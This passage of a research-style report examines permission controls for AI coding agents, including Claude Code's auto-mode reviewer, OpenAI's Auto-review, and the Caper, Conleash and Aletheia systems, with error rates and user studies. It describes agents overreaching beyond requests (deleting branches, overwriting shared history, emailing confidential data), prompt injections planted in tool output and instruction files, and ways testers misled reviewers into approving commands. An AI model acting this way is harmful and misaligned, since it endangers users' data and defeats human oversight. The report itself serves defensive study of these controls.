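6. If it still blocks the action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way, not a way around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running without anyone to ask, Claude Code ends the process.

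Version control restores only the files it tracks, and developers usually leave password files untracked. If an agent used its editing tool to overwrite a password file inside the project, no reviewer would check the edit and the user might not be able to undo it.

In step 1, Claude Code sets aside any allow rule that it recognises as permitting arbitrary code, such as a rule for every shell command or every Python program. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the reviewer. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules is incomplete. The rules that Claude Code sets aside stay in the user's settings file and apply again as soon as she leaves auto mode, so a loose allowlist does less harm only while auto mode is on.

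#### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything the agent wrote to explain itself, so the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually enter there. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

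Anthropic tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer also received the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overreaching actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The restriction makes a case like the missing package harder to judge. The reviewer would receive the developer's request to repair a test and the command to install a package, but not the error message that named the package. It would have to decide without evidence of whether the agent got the name from the test or from an attacker's web page.

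#### What counts as permission

Anthropic gives the reviewer a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security settings and running code copied from an unknown repository. An action can still go ahead if the user authorised it, but anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them. Anthropic has since changed the rules so that the reviewer should never approve leaks of code or passwords, even at the user's request. The user would have to run such a command herself or leave auto mode.

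By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the user is working in. The user can add her company's domains, storage and internal services, so she still has a list to maintain. But if she leaves something off, the reviewer decides whether to allow it, whereas a default-deny allowlist would always block it.

### How often auto mode is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the two stages together:

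| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught.

The 10,000 harmless actions came from Anthropic's own employees. A false alarm rate of 0.4% is low for a single action, but it adds up. If a session includes 200 reviewed actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

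$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 55\%.$$

Most wrongful blocks cost little, because the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way.

In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic cites blocks in roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if a typical session had 26 reviewed actions, false alarms at the March rate would by themselves produce a block in about 10% of sessions, so the figure can't show whether the blocks were right.

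The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it gave too much weight to an earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

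Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article don't leave everything to the reviewer. An engineer at Gusto checks each call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous deletion commands, and a manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that it is safe, and their precautions are more informative. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

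### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Codex keeps the agent in its sandbox and calls the reviewer only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox's boundary. In an example based on OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. The agent finds another way in 4 of those 7 cases and stops to ask the user in 3. Without Auto-review, all 720 would have interrupted the user.

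The two products differ in what they review and in what the reviewer knows:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions other than reading, searching and editing project files | Requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, and some calls to outside tools |
| Does the reviewer receive tool results? | No | Yes, those that seem relevant |
| Does it receive the agent's own messages? | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
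| When does it stop? | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. It could therefore read the error message that names the missing package, which auto mode's reviewer can't. But it could also read instructions an attacker planted in the same output. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They don't expect any system of this type to offer guarantees.

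In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. It refused 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data. When the test also included attacks that deleted or altered data, the rate fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor.

OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that its employees had approved. The reviewer therefore rarely refuses requests that employees would allow, but this comparison assumes the employees were right. If some of them approved requests without checking them, a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been better decisions.

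OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", and it warns that such broad rules can remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to guard. Auto-review was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested Codex, and users who turned it on had to accept it for every tool in the session.

### Tests by other organisations

The companies themselves ran all the tests above. Anthropic has since worked with two outside organisations, besides the vendor that ran its test with 1,053 paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version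 caught about half of those the old one had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't say whether it paid for the pilot.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, or about 2 of 2,160 attempts if that figure covers the same three models. Auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. Auto-review had more to prevent, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's unrestricted mode. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has released a newer version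 of Auto-review, which could change the comparison.

Researchers with no tie to Anthropic have tested auto mode under less favourable conditions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested it on AmPermBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that automated permission systems missed some cases in which an agent exceeded its authority.

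Sharma and colleagues found another limit while preparing their measurements. When they used the user's message to instruct the agent to make a particular call, auto mode allowed every call they tried. This fits the design, because the reviewer treats the user's words as authorisation. It suggests that auto mode may give little protection to someone who pastes in a bug report or a set of instructions without reading it.

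#### Judging a command by its effects

When a command's text doesn't reveal what the command will do, neither more context nor better judgment helps. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Caper. Before each command, Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command with the network off. It gives a model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If not, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

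The evaluation compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode. In 102 tasks, an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote one of the user's files. The six systems allowed the damage in 35.3% to 94.1% of these tasks, and Caper allowed it in 7.8%. Each task also had a version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of these. In a separate set of 682 tasks with other kinds of harm, the harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks with the existing systems and in 6.7% with Caper.

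The researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as auto mode's reviewer, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. They also designed Caper, wrote the 102 tasks and ran each only once. But a reviewer that reads only the request and the command receives identical input for a dangerous task and its safe twin, so it can't tell them apart however capable it is.

Caper turns the network off because it can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, and could not undo an upload. The researchers say it could allow access to approved package registries, since a rollback removes whatever the agent downloaded.

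### Rules that users write beforehand

Rules appeal to people who want to decide for themselves but don't want to answer a prompt every time. Yan tested rules in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Yan did the study without an employer or sponsor, so it lacks the commercial interest behind much of the other evidence.

Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. It attempted 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Participants worked under one of three designs:

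- Prompt for every action: the participant allowed or refused all 18.
- Automated review: a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant.
- Rules written beforehand: the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

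| | Prompt for every action | Automated review | Rules written beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They answered far fewer prompts than people who saw every action, but Yan couldn't show that they saved any time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

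#### Why the rules stopped so little

Most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved 133. The "allow" rules let only 15 run, and the "never" rules blocked 31.

None of the day's tasks required access to private information, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". "Ask" was a reasonable choice because they didn't know in advance what the tasks would require, but those who chose it approved about two thirds of the requests for access.

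It is harder to explain why people who wrote rules approved more of the overreach they saw. They received prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so anyone who felt strongly enough about a category to choose "never" saw no prompts for it. But the share of overreach blocked, which counts every person and every action, was still the lowest of the three. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already taken precautions, though Yan's data can't be used to test this.

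#### How firm the comparison is

Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited 19 more for the rules design alone, bringing that group to 35. These later recruits don't seem to have caused the result. Among the first 94 people, those with rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than those who saw every action, though only 16 people had rules.

With everyone included and after adjusting for differences between the actions, the gap was 20.1 points, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1. The gap between rules and automated review was 14.5 points, with a range of 3.2 to 25.8. Making several comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. When Yan corrected for this, only the gap between rules and a prompt for every action remained statistically significant, so the evidence that rules do worse than automated review is weaker.

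The 53.9% also doesn't show that the automated reviewer misses overreach, because it measures how participants answered. Yan had the model make its decisions before the study, and it referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, along with three that the tasks required. If the model had blocked those ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have prevented the ride to the airport.

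### Why these people blocked more than the testers

With a prompt for every action, Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach, over four times the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked. They weren't just refusing more of everything, since they allowed 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap:

- Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, such as posting publicly that the user is travelling. The testers had to interpret commands.
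- Yan's participants answered 18 prompts at most, while some testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one appeared.
- Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Each tester saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones.
- Yan's participants had nothing to do but supervise. The testers were trying to get through a coding session.

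Yan's preparation may also have made participants more wary. Before the day began, they all answered eight questions about what an assistant should do by itself, such as whether it should read private messages without being told to. The questions covered every kind of overreach in the study except an unrequested phone call to the airport. Of the participants who saw every action, 88% approved that call. But the call was also the most harmless of the seven kinds of overreach, so the questions may have made no difference.

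Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most. Yan's automated review filtered out routine requests and referred only the doubtful ones to the user. Although seven of its ten prompts were about overreach, participants blocked slightly less of it than people who saw all 18 actions. The difference may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that filtering alone improves people's answers.

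An action can also count as overreach in Yan's study without being dangerous. A user who didn't ask for travel insurance may be glad to have it for $12, so approving it isn't necessarily a mistake. Hardly anyone would want the commands in Anthropic's test, so the testers' low score is more worrying than a direct comparison of the percentages suggests.

### Predicting the user's answer

A model can also imitate a particular user instead of applying a company's criteria. Wu, Yang and colleagues tried this with decisions about sharing personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). They asked roughly 200 people to imagine training an assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could pass certain data to a tool, such as a passport number to a travel booking service. The choices were always share, share this once, refuse this once,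 or never share.

The researchers combined two methods to predict a user's answers. A language model received the user's earlier answers, along with details such as her age group and attitude to privacy. A second program found people who had given similar answers and used theirs to fill in the gaps. Together, the two methods predicted 85.1% of answers correctly.

Wu and colleagues tested their system only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out every case in which the user wanted to decide again next time. A program that always shared would have been right on 69% of the 7,563 remaining answers. Their system was right on 66.9% when it had no earlier answers from the user, and on 77.7% when it had answers about one to four earlier requests, so most of its value comes from knowing the individual.

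Wrongly sharing data is also worse than wrongly withholding it, because the user can correct a refusal but can't take back her passport number once it has been shared. The system agreed to share data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had said "never". Out of 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers, it would share data against the user's wishes about 47 times and withhold data she was willing to share about 103 times.

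One remedy is to let the system decide only when it is confident. This raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user would have to decide the rest. Accuracy also varied a lot between users, averaging 69.7% for the fifth whom the system predicted worst, partly because their choices varied more from one area of life to another.

#### Fatigue or preference

A system that learns from users' answers will also learn their mistakes, so it can predict an answer perfectly and still make a bad decision. In the same study, when people mistakenly thought a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary.

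The problem is likely to be worse with real permission prompts. Wu and colleagues' participants answered a short series of questions after thinking about privacy, whereas a developer may have approved most of her past prompts without reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so a program that approved everything would predict their answers with 97% accuracy without blocking anything. Salerno and colleagues' warning about repeated approvals applies to any system trained on such approvals.

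Michael and Roesner make a related criticism of two proposals that turn a user's answers into policy without letting her prevent or reverse the change. These systems assume that a decision she made once will suit all later circumstances. Yan's results show that this assumption is unsafe. In 56 cases, a participant who had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a certain kind of action later received a prompt about it, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved. These participants may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may have given in, but a system that learned from their approvals would treat either as a preference.

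Yan suggests using repeated answers only to propose a narrower rule, which the user has to confirm. For example, if the user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could offer to allow those without asking and keep asking about everyone else. This limits the effect of a careless approval, though a user who approves prompts without reading them may confirm the rule the same way.

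## Keeping exceptions narrow and taking them back

An exception does less harm if it permits little and lasts only as long as the work requires it. Designers have tried limiting what a saved approval covers, making approvals expire, and testing whether the work still depends on them. Employers can also prevent users from changing the list.

### Approvals that cover only part of a tool

Agents often reach services such as email and file storage through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to outside tools. When a user clicks "Always Allow" for one of these tools, Claude Code and similar agents save an approval for the whole tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search her sales folder for prices and saves the approval. The agent can then search her entire home folder without asking her again. If she saves an approval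 to email one brochure, the agent can email any file to anyone.

Their system, Conleash, sits between the agent and its MCP tools and reuses an approval only within stated bounds. It describes each call by four properties:

1. where the data comes from
2. where the data goes
3. whether the data is sensitive
4. what the call does, such as read, write, delete or run a program

Let $c_k$ be property $k$ of a new call, and $a_k$ the same property of a saved approval. The approval covers the call only if

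$$c_k \sqsubseteq a_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no broader than". If the user has approved reading ordinary files in her project folder, the agent can read another such file without asking her again. Deleting the file would exceed the approval because its effect goes beyond reading, and reading a password file in the same folder would exceed it because that file is more sensitive than an ordinary one.

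The properties are coarse, and every public internet address falls into a single class. So an approval can also include a pattern, such as a folder or an address, that later calls must match.

Conleash handles each call as follows:

1. A language model translates the call into the four properties.
2. If the call breaks a prohibition that the user has written, such as never sending files from outside the project to outsiders, Conleash blocks it. No approval can override a prohibition.
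3. If an approval covers the call and no equally specific rule conflicts with it, the call runs.
4. Otherwise, Conleash prompts the user and offers approvals of different breadth, for example for this file, its folder or the folder above.
5. Conleash saves the option she chooses as a rule. If the call runs, it also updates its record of sensitive data, so a compressed copy of a secret file still counts as secret.

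Her choice in step 4 determines how much the list allows. If she merges two approvals for single files into one for their folder, she will see fewer prompts, but the approval will also cover files she has never considered. Conleash leaves this choice to the user, and a tired user may pick the broadest option every time.

#### How reliably Conleash enforces the bounds

Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 simulated sessions with 3,538 calls. It made the right decision for 98.2% of the calls, letting through 98.3% of the harmless ones and catching 99.4% of those that should have led to a prompt or a block. It did worst at enforcing users' prohibitions. Among sessions that broke one, it stopped the violation in 86.4% of those that used one tool server and 73.9% of those that used several. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to meetings because its rules couldn't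 distinguish outsiders from colleagues.

A language model generated the sessions, and the researchers determined the right decisions using Conleash's own definitions. The scores therefore measure how reliably Conleash enforces its boundaries, not whether users would choose the same ones.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 calls went beyond an earlier approval. Conleash caught 278 of these, approvals for a whole tool would have caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode caught 6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose, to judge whether an action is dangerous. But it let an agent delete a folder in one project when the user had approved work only in another.

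Many of the other calls were probably harmless. If each of the 278 led to a prompt, users would answer between five and six per session, so narrow approvals can still leave a lot of prompts.

Conleash can also be slow. Li and colleagues emphasise the 8.2 milliseconds it takes to compare each call with the rules, but the model took another 4.69 seconds to translate each call, or nearly 8 minutes over 100 calls. They suggest preparing translations in advance to avoid most of this delay.

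#### The study with 16 people

Li and colleagues then asked 16 people to try Conleash and an ordinary interface that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for a whole tool. Each person supervised three recorded tasks with each interface, and the researchers varied the order. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request, for instance by emailing confidential revenue data to outside contractors.

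Participants chose a bounded "Always Allow" for 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% for "Always Allow" in the ordinary interface. Conleash's saved approvals let 41.9% of tool calls run without a prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred Conleash.

The main results don't include how often participants refused the actions that went too far, so it isn't clear that Conleash led to better decisions. The participants also seem to have behaved differently from usual. Beforehand, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, yet they rarely chose it with the ordinary interface. A researcher moderated each session over a video call, which may have made them more careful.

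Some evidence from everyday use suggests that people will choose narrower permissions. *What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, 2021) reports that Android users who could limit an app's access to their location did so about 80% of the time. N-Marandi, who worked on Android at Google, gives no further details of this figure.

In three further tasks, participants each wrote a prohibition and then worked with a live agent. Conleash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to enforce. However, participants wrote these prohibitions because the researchers asked them to. In Yan's experiment, people could choose "never" for whole categories of action but seldom did.

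If people save approvals 3.5 times as often, their lists will grow faster, though each entry permits less. Conleash's rules can't include a time limit such as "allow for today", so even a narrow entry stays until somebody removes it.

### Permissions that expire

Since version 11, Android has withdrawn an app's permissions if nobody uses the app for a few months. Visontay and Jiang (2021), in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, announced that Google would extend this to phones running Android 6 to 10. The reset applies only to permissions that an app requests through a prompt, so the app can ask for them again. According to *Android 12*, a post on a personal blog, the delay on the blogger's phone was 90 days.

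In May 2021, N-Marandi reported that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in the previous 14 days. Phones evidently hold many permissions for apps that nobody opens. The Android Open Source Project notes that the average user has installed more than 50 apps and leaves many unused for long periods. The reset count doesn't measure how many people later granted the permissions again, or how often a reset stopped something they wanted.

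A reset can cause problems for apps that work in the background. According to Android Developers' *App hibernation*, Android counts an app as used if another app calls on it, as happens with password managers, but not if it only runs scheduled jobs or sets alarms. Since Android 12, unused apps also hibernate and can't run background jobs or send push notifications. A user who relies on such an app might not notice that it has stopped.

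Google therefore makes exceptions to the expiry. Android exempts some apps automatically. Visontay and Jiang explain how a developer can ask users to turn off the reset for an app that works mainly in the background. The blogger could exempt apps one at a time but found no way to turn off the reset for all of them. He or she suggested running a workaround every 90 days.

#### Expiry on an agent's allowlist

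In the earlier illustration, a developer saved about 1.94 new entries a week, or 100 a year. If every entry expired after 90 days and she renewed none of them, her list would level off at

$$1.94 \times \frac{90}{7} \approx 25 \text{ entries.}$$

She will need some of the expired entries again, though. When the agent next tries to use one, the software refuses and prompts her. Suppose she needs a share $r$ of the entries again after they expire, and saves each of them for another 90 days. Her list then levels off at $25/(1-r)$ entries, and the expiry causes $1.94\,r/(1-r)$ extra prompts a week:

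| Share of expired entries renewed | Entries on the list in the long run | Extra prompts a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 |
| Half | 50 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 125 | 7.8 |

She receives 20 requests a week, so at 80% the expiry adds almost 40% more prompts. The extra prompts are for things she has approved before and still needs, so the right answer will usually be "yes", and people learn to stop reading prompts like that. She might also avoid the extra prompts by replacing several expired entries with one broader entry, which would need renewing only once every 90 days.

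Android avoids most unnecessary prompts because permissions expire only after a period without use. If an agent's software did the same, an entry in regular use would never expire, but broad entries would also survive. An entry that allows every Python program would match something almost every day, while one for a single package maintainer's domain would probably lapse. The list would mainly lose its narrowest entries, which are the least dangerous. An unwanted use, such as an upload to github.com prompted by a planted instruction, would also renew an entry.

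The software could record which commands each broad allowlist entry let through. After 90 days, for example, it could offer to replace an entry for all Python programs with entries for the three scripts the agent ran. This would narrow the list without removing anything the agent had recently used, though it would keep any command the agent had used unnecessarily.

### Testing whether a permission is needed

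A usage log can't show whether a permission was necessary. For example, the standard solution to the COBOL task in Boundary-Bench downloads a compiler it doesn't need, and the log would record the download as network use.

*Aletheia* tests necessity by the method described earlier, repeating a task with one permission removed. The paper applies it to the instruction files in code repositories. These files tell coding agents how to work on a project, and an attacker can plant instructions in them. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the instruction file tells it to upload an archive to another machine first. A model translates the upload into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other machine. Aletheia withdraws these permissions one at a time and restores the project to its original state before each run. The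 agent still receives the upload instruction, even when the sandbox blocks part of the upload.

Let $Y$ be the result with every permission and $Y^{-p}$ the result without permission $p$. If $A(C)$ and $A(C^{-p})$ are the sets of actions the sandbox allowed in the two runs, then $p$ is unnecessary for the task when

$$\text{Pass}(Y) \land \text{Pass}(Y^{-p}) \land A(C^{-p}) \subsetneq A(C).$$

The last condition requires the second sandbox to have allowed strictly less than the first. Otherwise, overlapping permissions could make the test misleading. If one permission covers a file and another covers its whole folder, withdrawing the first leaves the file accessible, so the agent's success doesn't prove it could work without the file.

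Aletheia flagged all 314 instruction files that contained attacks, and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. But every test used the same task, renaming a function, and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires little more than editing a source file, so almost any extra permission would be unnecessary. Aletheia presumably flagged so few harmless files because most of them called for few extra permissions. Harmless files with instructions for publishing a release, for example, might cause more false alarms.

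#### Using the test to shorten an allowlist

The same test could in principle find unnecessary entries on an allowlist that a user has built up through approvals, but Aletheia's evaluation didn't cover this. One difficulty is that an entry may be unnecessary only because another one does the same job. If an agent has two editing tools, it can lose either one but not both. The user would therefore have to remove each unnecessary entry before testing the next.

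Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. Suppose an agent completes a task 80% of the time, whether or not it has a given permission. A run with the permission and a run without it will both succeed only 64% of the time, so a single comparison would miss an unnecessary permission in more than a third of cases. A failure in the first run affects every comparison, because Aletheia compares all the later runs with it. Repeating the runs would help but would cost more.

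The greater risk is removing a permission that the agent needs only rarely. Suppose 1 task in 50 needs a certain entry, and the user tests it on 20 typical tasks. The chance that none of them needs it is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%,$$

so she would probably conclude that she can remove it. To have a 95% chance of including at least one task that needs the entry, she would have to test about 150 tasks. Rarely used permissions can also be urgent. A developer may need to reverse a faulty release only twice a year, but when she does, she can't afford to discover that the agent no longer has access.

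If an agent needs a permission that its user has removed from the allowlist, she can approve the request after a short delay, provided she is at her desk. If the agent is working overnight with nobody to ask, the task fails. It therefore makes sense to prune a supervised agent's list more aggressively than an unsupervised agent's. For important permissions that are rarely needed, the user could replace the allow rule with an "ask" rule, so she can still grant access when necessary.

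### Lists that an employer controls

A developer working alone has to do this pruning herself, but a company can give the job to an administrator who doesn't benefit from each exception. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes how an administrator can set rules for Claude Code on every employee's computer that override the employees' own settings. One of its examples denies access to files that usually hold passwords, disables bypassPermissions mode and makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules that employees have saved. Administrators can also disable auto mode.

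Central settings also make it quicker to withdraw a permission. Claude Code checks for changes to the company's online settings every hour, and most changes take effect in sessions that are already running. An administrator who learns that an attacker has taken over a package maintainer's domain could remove the domain from hundreds of lists within a few hours.

However, an administrator has to configure the settings carefully. By default, Claude Code combines many of the company's lists with the employee's own, so an employee can still add entries. Anthropic provides locks that restrict the permitted domains and readable folders to the company's lists. When the domain lock is on, Claude Code blocks unlisted domains without asking the employee for approval. But Anthropic's sandbox documentation describes no such lock for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and employees can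 always extend that list.

A company may also believe that rules are in force when they aren't. Claude Code can receive settings from several sources, and by default it takes nearly all of them from the highest-ranked one. For example, an administrator might put deny rules in a file on each computer, and a colleague might later use Anthropic's online console to choose which model employees use. Claude Code would then ignore the deny rules without displaying a warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped. The rules also don't apply to every kind of session. One that runs on Anthropic's servers, for instance, doesn't read a file on the employee's computer.

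#### Older approaches to company allowlists

Companies used allowlists to control which programs could run on their computers long before they had AI agents. In 2015, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (SP 800-167), which recommends testing allowlisting software in a monitoring mode before letting it block anything. The guide also warns against identifying programs only by simple attributes such as name or location, and recommends stronger ones such as digital signatures.

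A monitoring period would be useful for agents too, but it would be less reassuring, because an agent may need a new domain for tomorrow's task, while an office computer runs much the same programs every month. If the administrator allowed everything the agent did during the trial, the list would include actions it hadn't needed to take.

Google's Upvote lets employees vote to permit a program that the company's security software has blocked, and allows the program once it has enough votes. This gives administrators less to do, and one careless vote can't get a program allowed. But people vote for software they want to use, so the votes are better evidence of demand than of safety. If five people had to approve a dangerous request, and each independently approved it as often as Anthropic's paid testers did, the request would still pass 48% of the time. Real voters would probably be less independent,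 since colleagues on the same project may all be waiting for the same program.

### Emergency overrides

An organisation can also let people override a refusal immediately and check afterwards whether they had a good reason. Hospitals do this because a doctor who can't open a patient's record may be unable to treat the patient safely. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examines logs from a Norwegian electronic record system to see how staff used such an override, which let them open records outside their normal access by giving a reason.

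Staff routinely used the override, which was meant for exceptional cases. In one month, they used it to open the records of just over half of the patients in the log, and more than 40% of users used it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that there were far too many overrides for anyone to check the log for misuse. The reasons staff gave were also only limited help in telling proper access from improper access.

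If so many hospital staff need an override to do ordinary work, the normal permissions are probably too narrow, and the logs don't show that staff were careless. The hospitals could have used the logs to find the most common legitimate needs and widened the normal permissions to cover them, leaving fewer overrides to check.

The same would apply to a company that let developers override an agent's allowlist. Overrides would work well if each developer used them a few times a year and somebody read every explanation. If developers used them as often as Claude Code's users start sessions in bypassPermissions mode, nobody could review them all by hand. A later audit also can't undo a leak, so overrides are better suited to actions the company can reverse than to uploads.

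### Whether central control moves the exceptions elsewhere

If an administrator locks the list, employees will grant themselves fewer exceptions in Claude Code. They still need the same things for their work, however, so a developer whose agent can't reach a package maintainer's domain might download the package at home and bring it in, or install a different agent. Claude Code's managed settings don't apply to OpenCode, for example, which allows nearly everything by default.

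Developers may switch to unapproved agents when their employer restricts the approved one, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The employees Sasse describes got around a restriction in a similar way when they emailed copies of access-controlled documents, and the compliance budget would predict that developers will do the same once their patience runs out. However, Sasse's employees were office workers under ordinary security policies.

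A company can't tell from a falling number of exceptions whether developers have adapted to the allowlist or moved to another tool. It also needs to know which agents are running on its computers and whether developers are finishing their work. If exceptions fall while unapproved agents spread, developers are using agents with loose permissions that the company can't inspect.

How quickly an administrator responds probably matters a lot. If the developer has to wait two days for permission to download a package, she loses far more than the 10 minutes assumed earlier and will be more tempted to use another agent. A faster response would reduce that temptation, but an administrator who has to answer hundreds of requests a day within minutes may start approving them as readily as users approve permission prompts.
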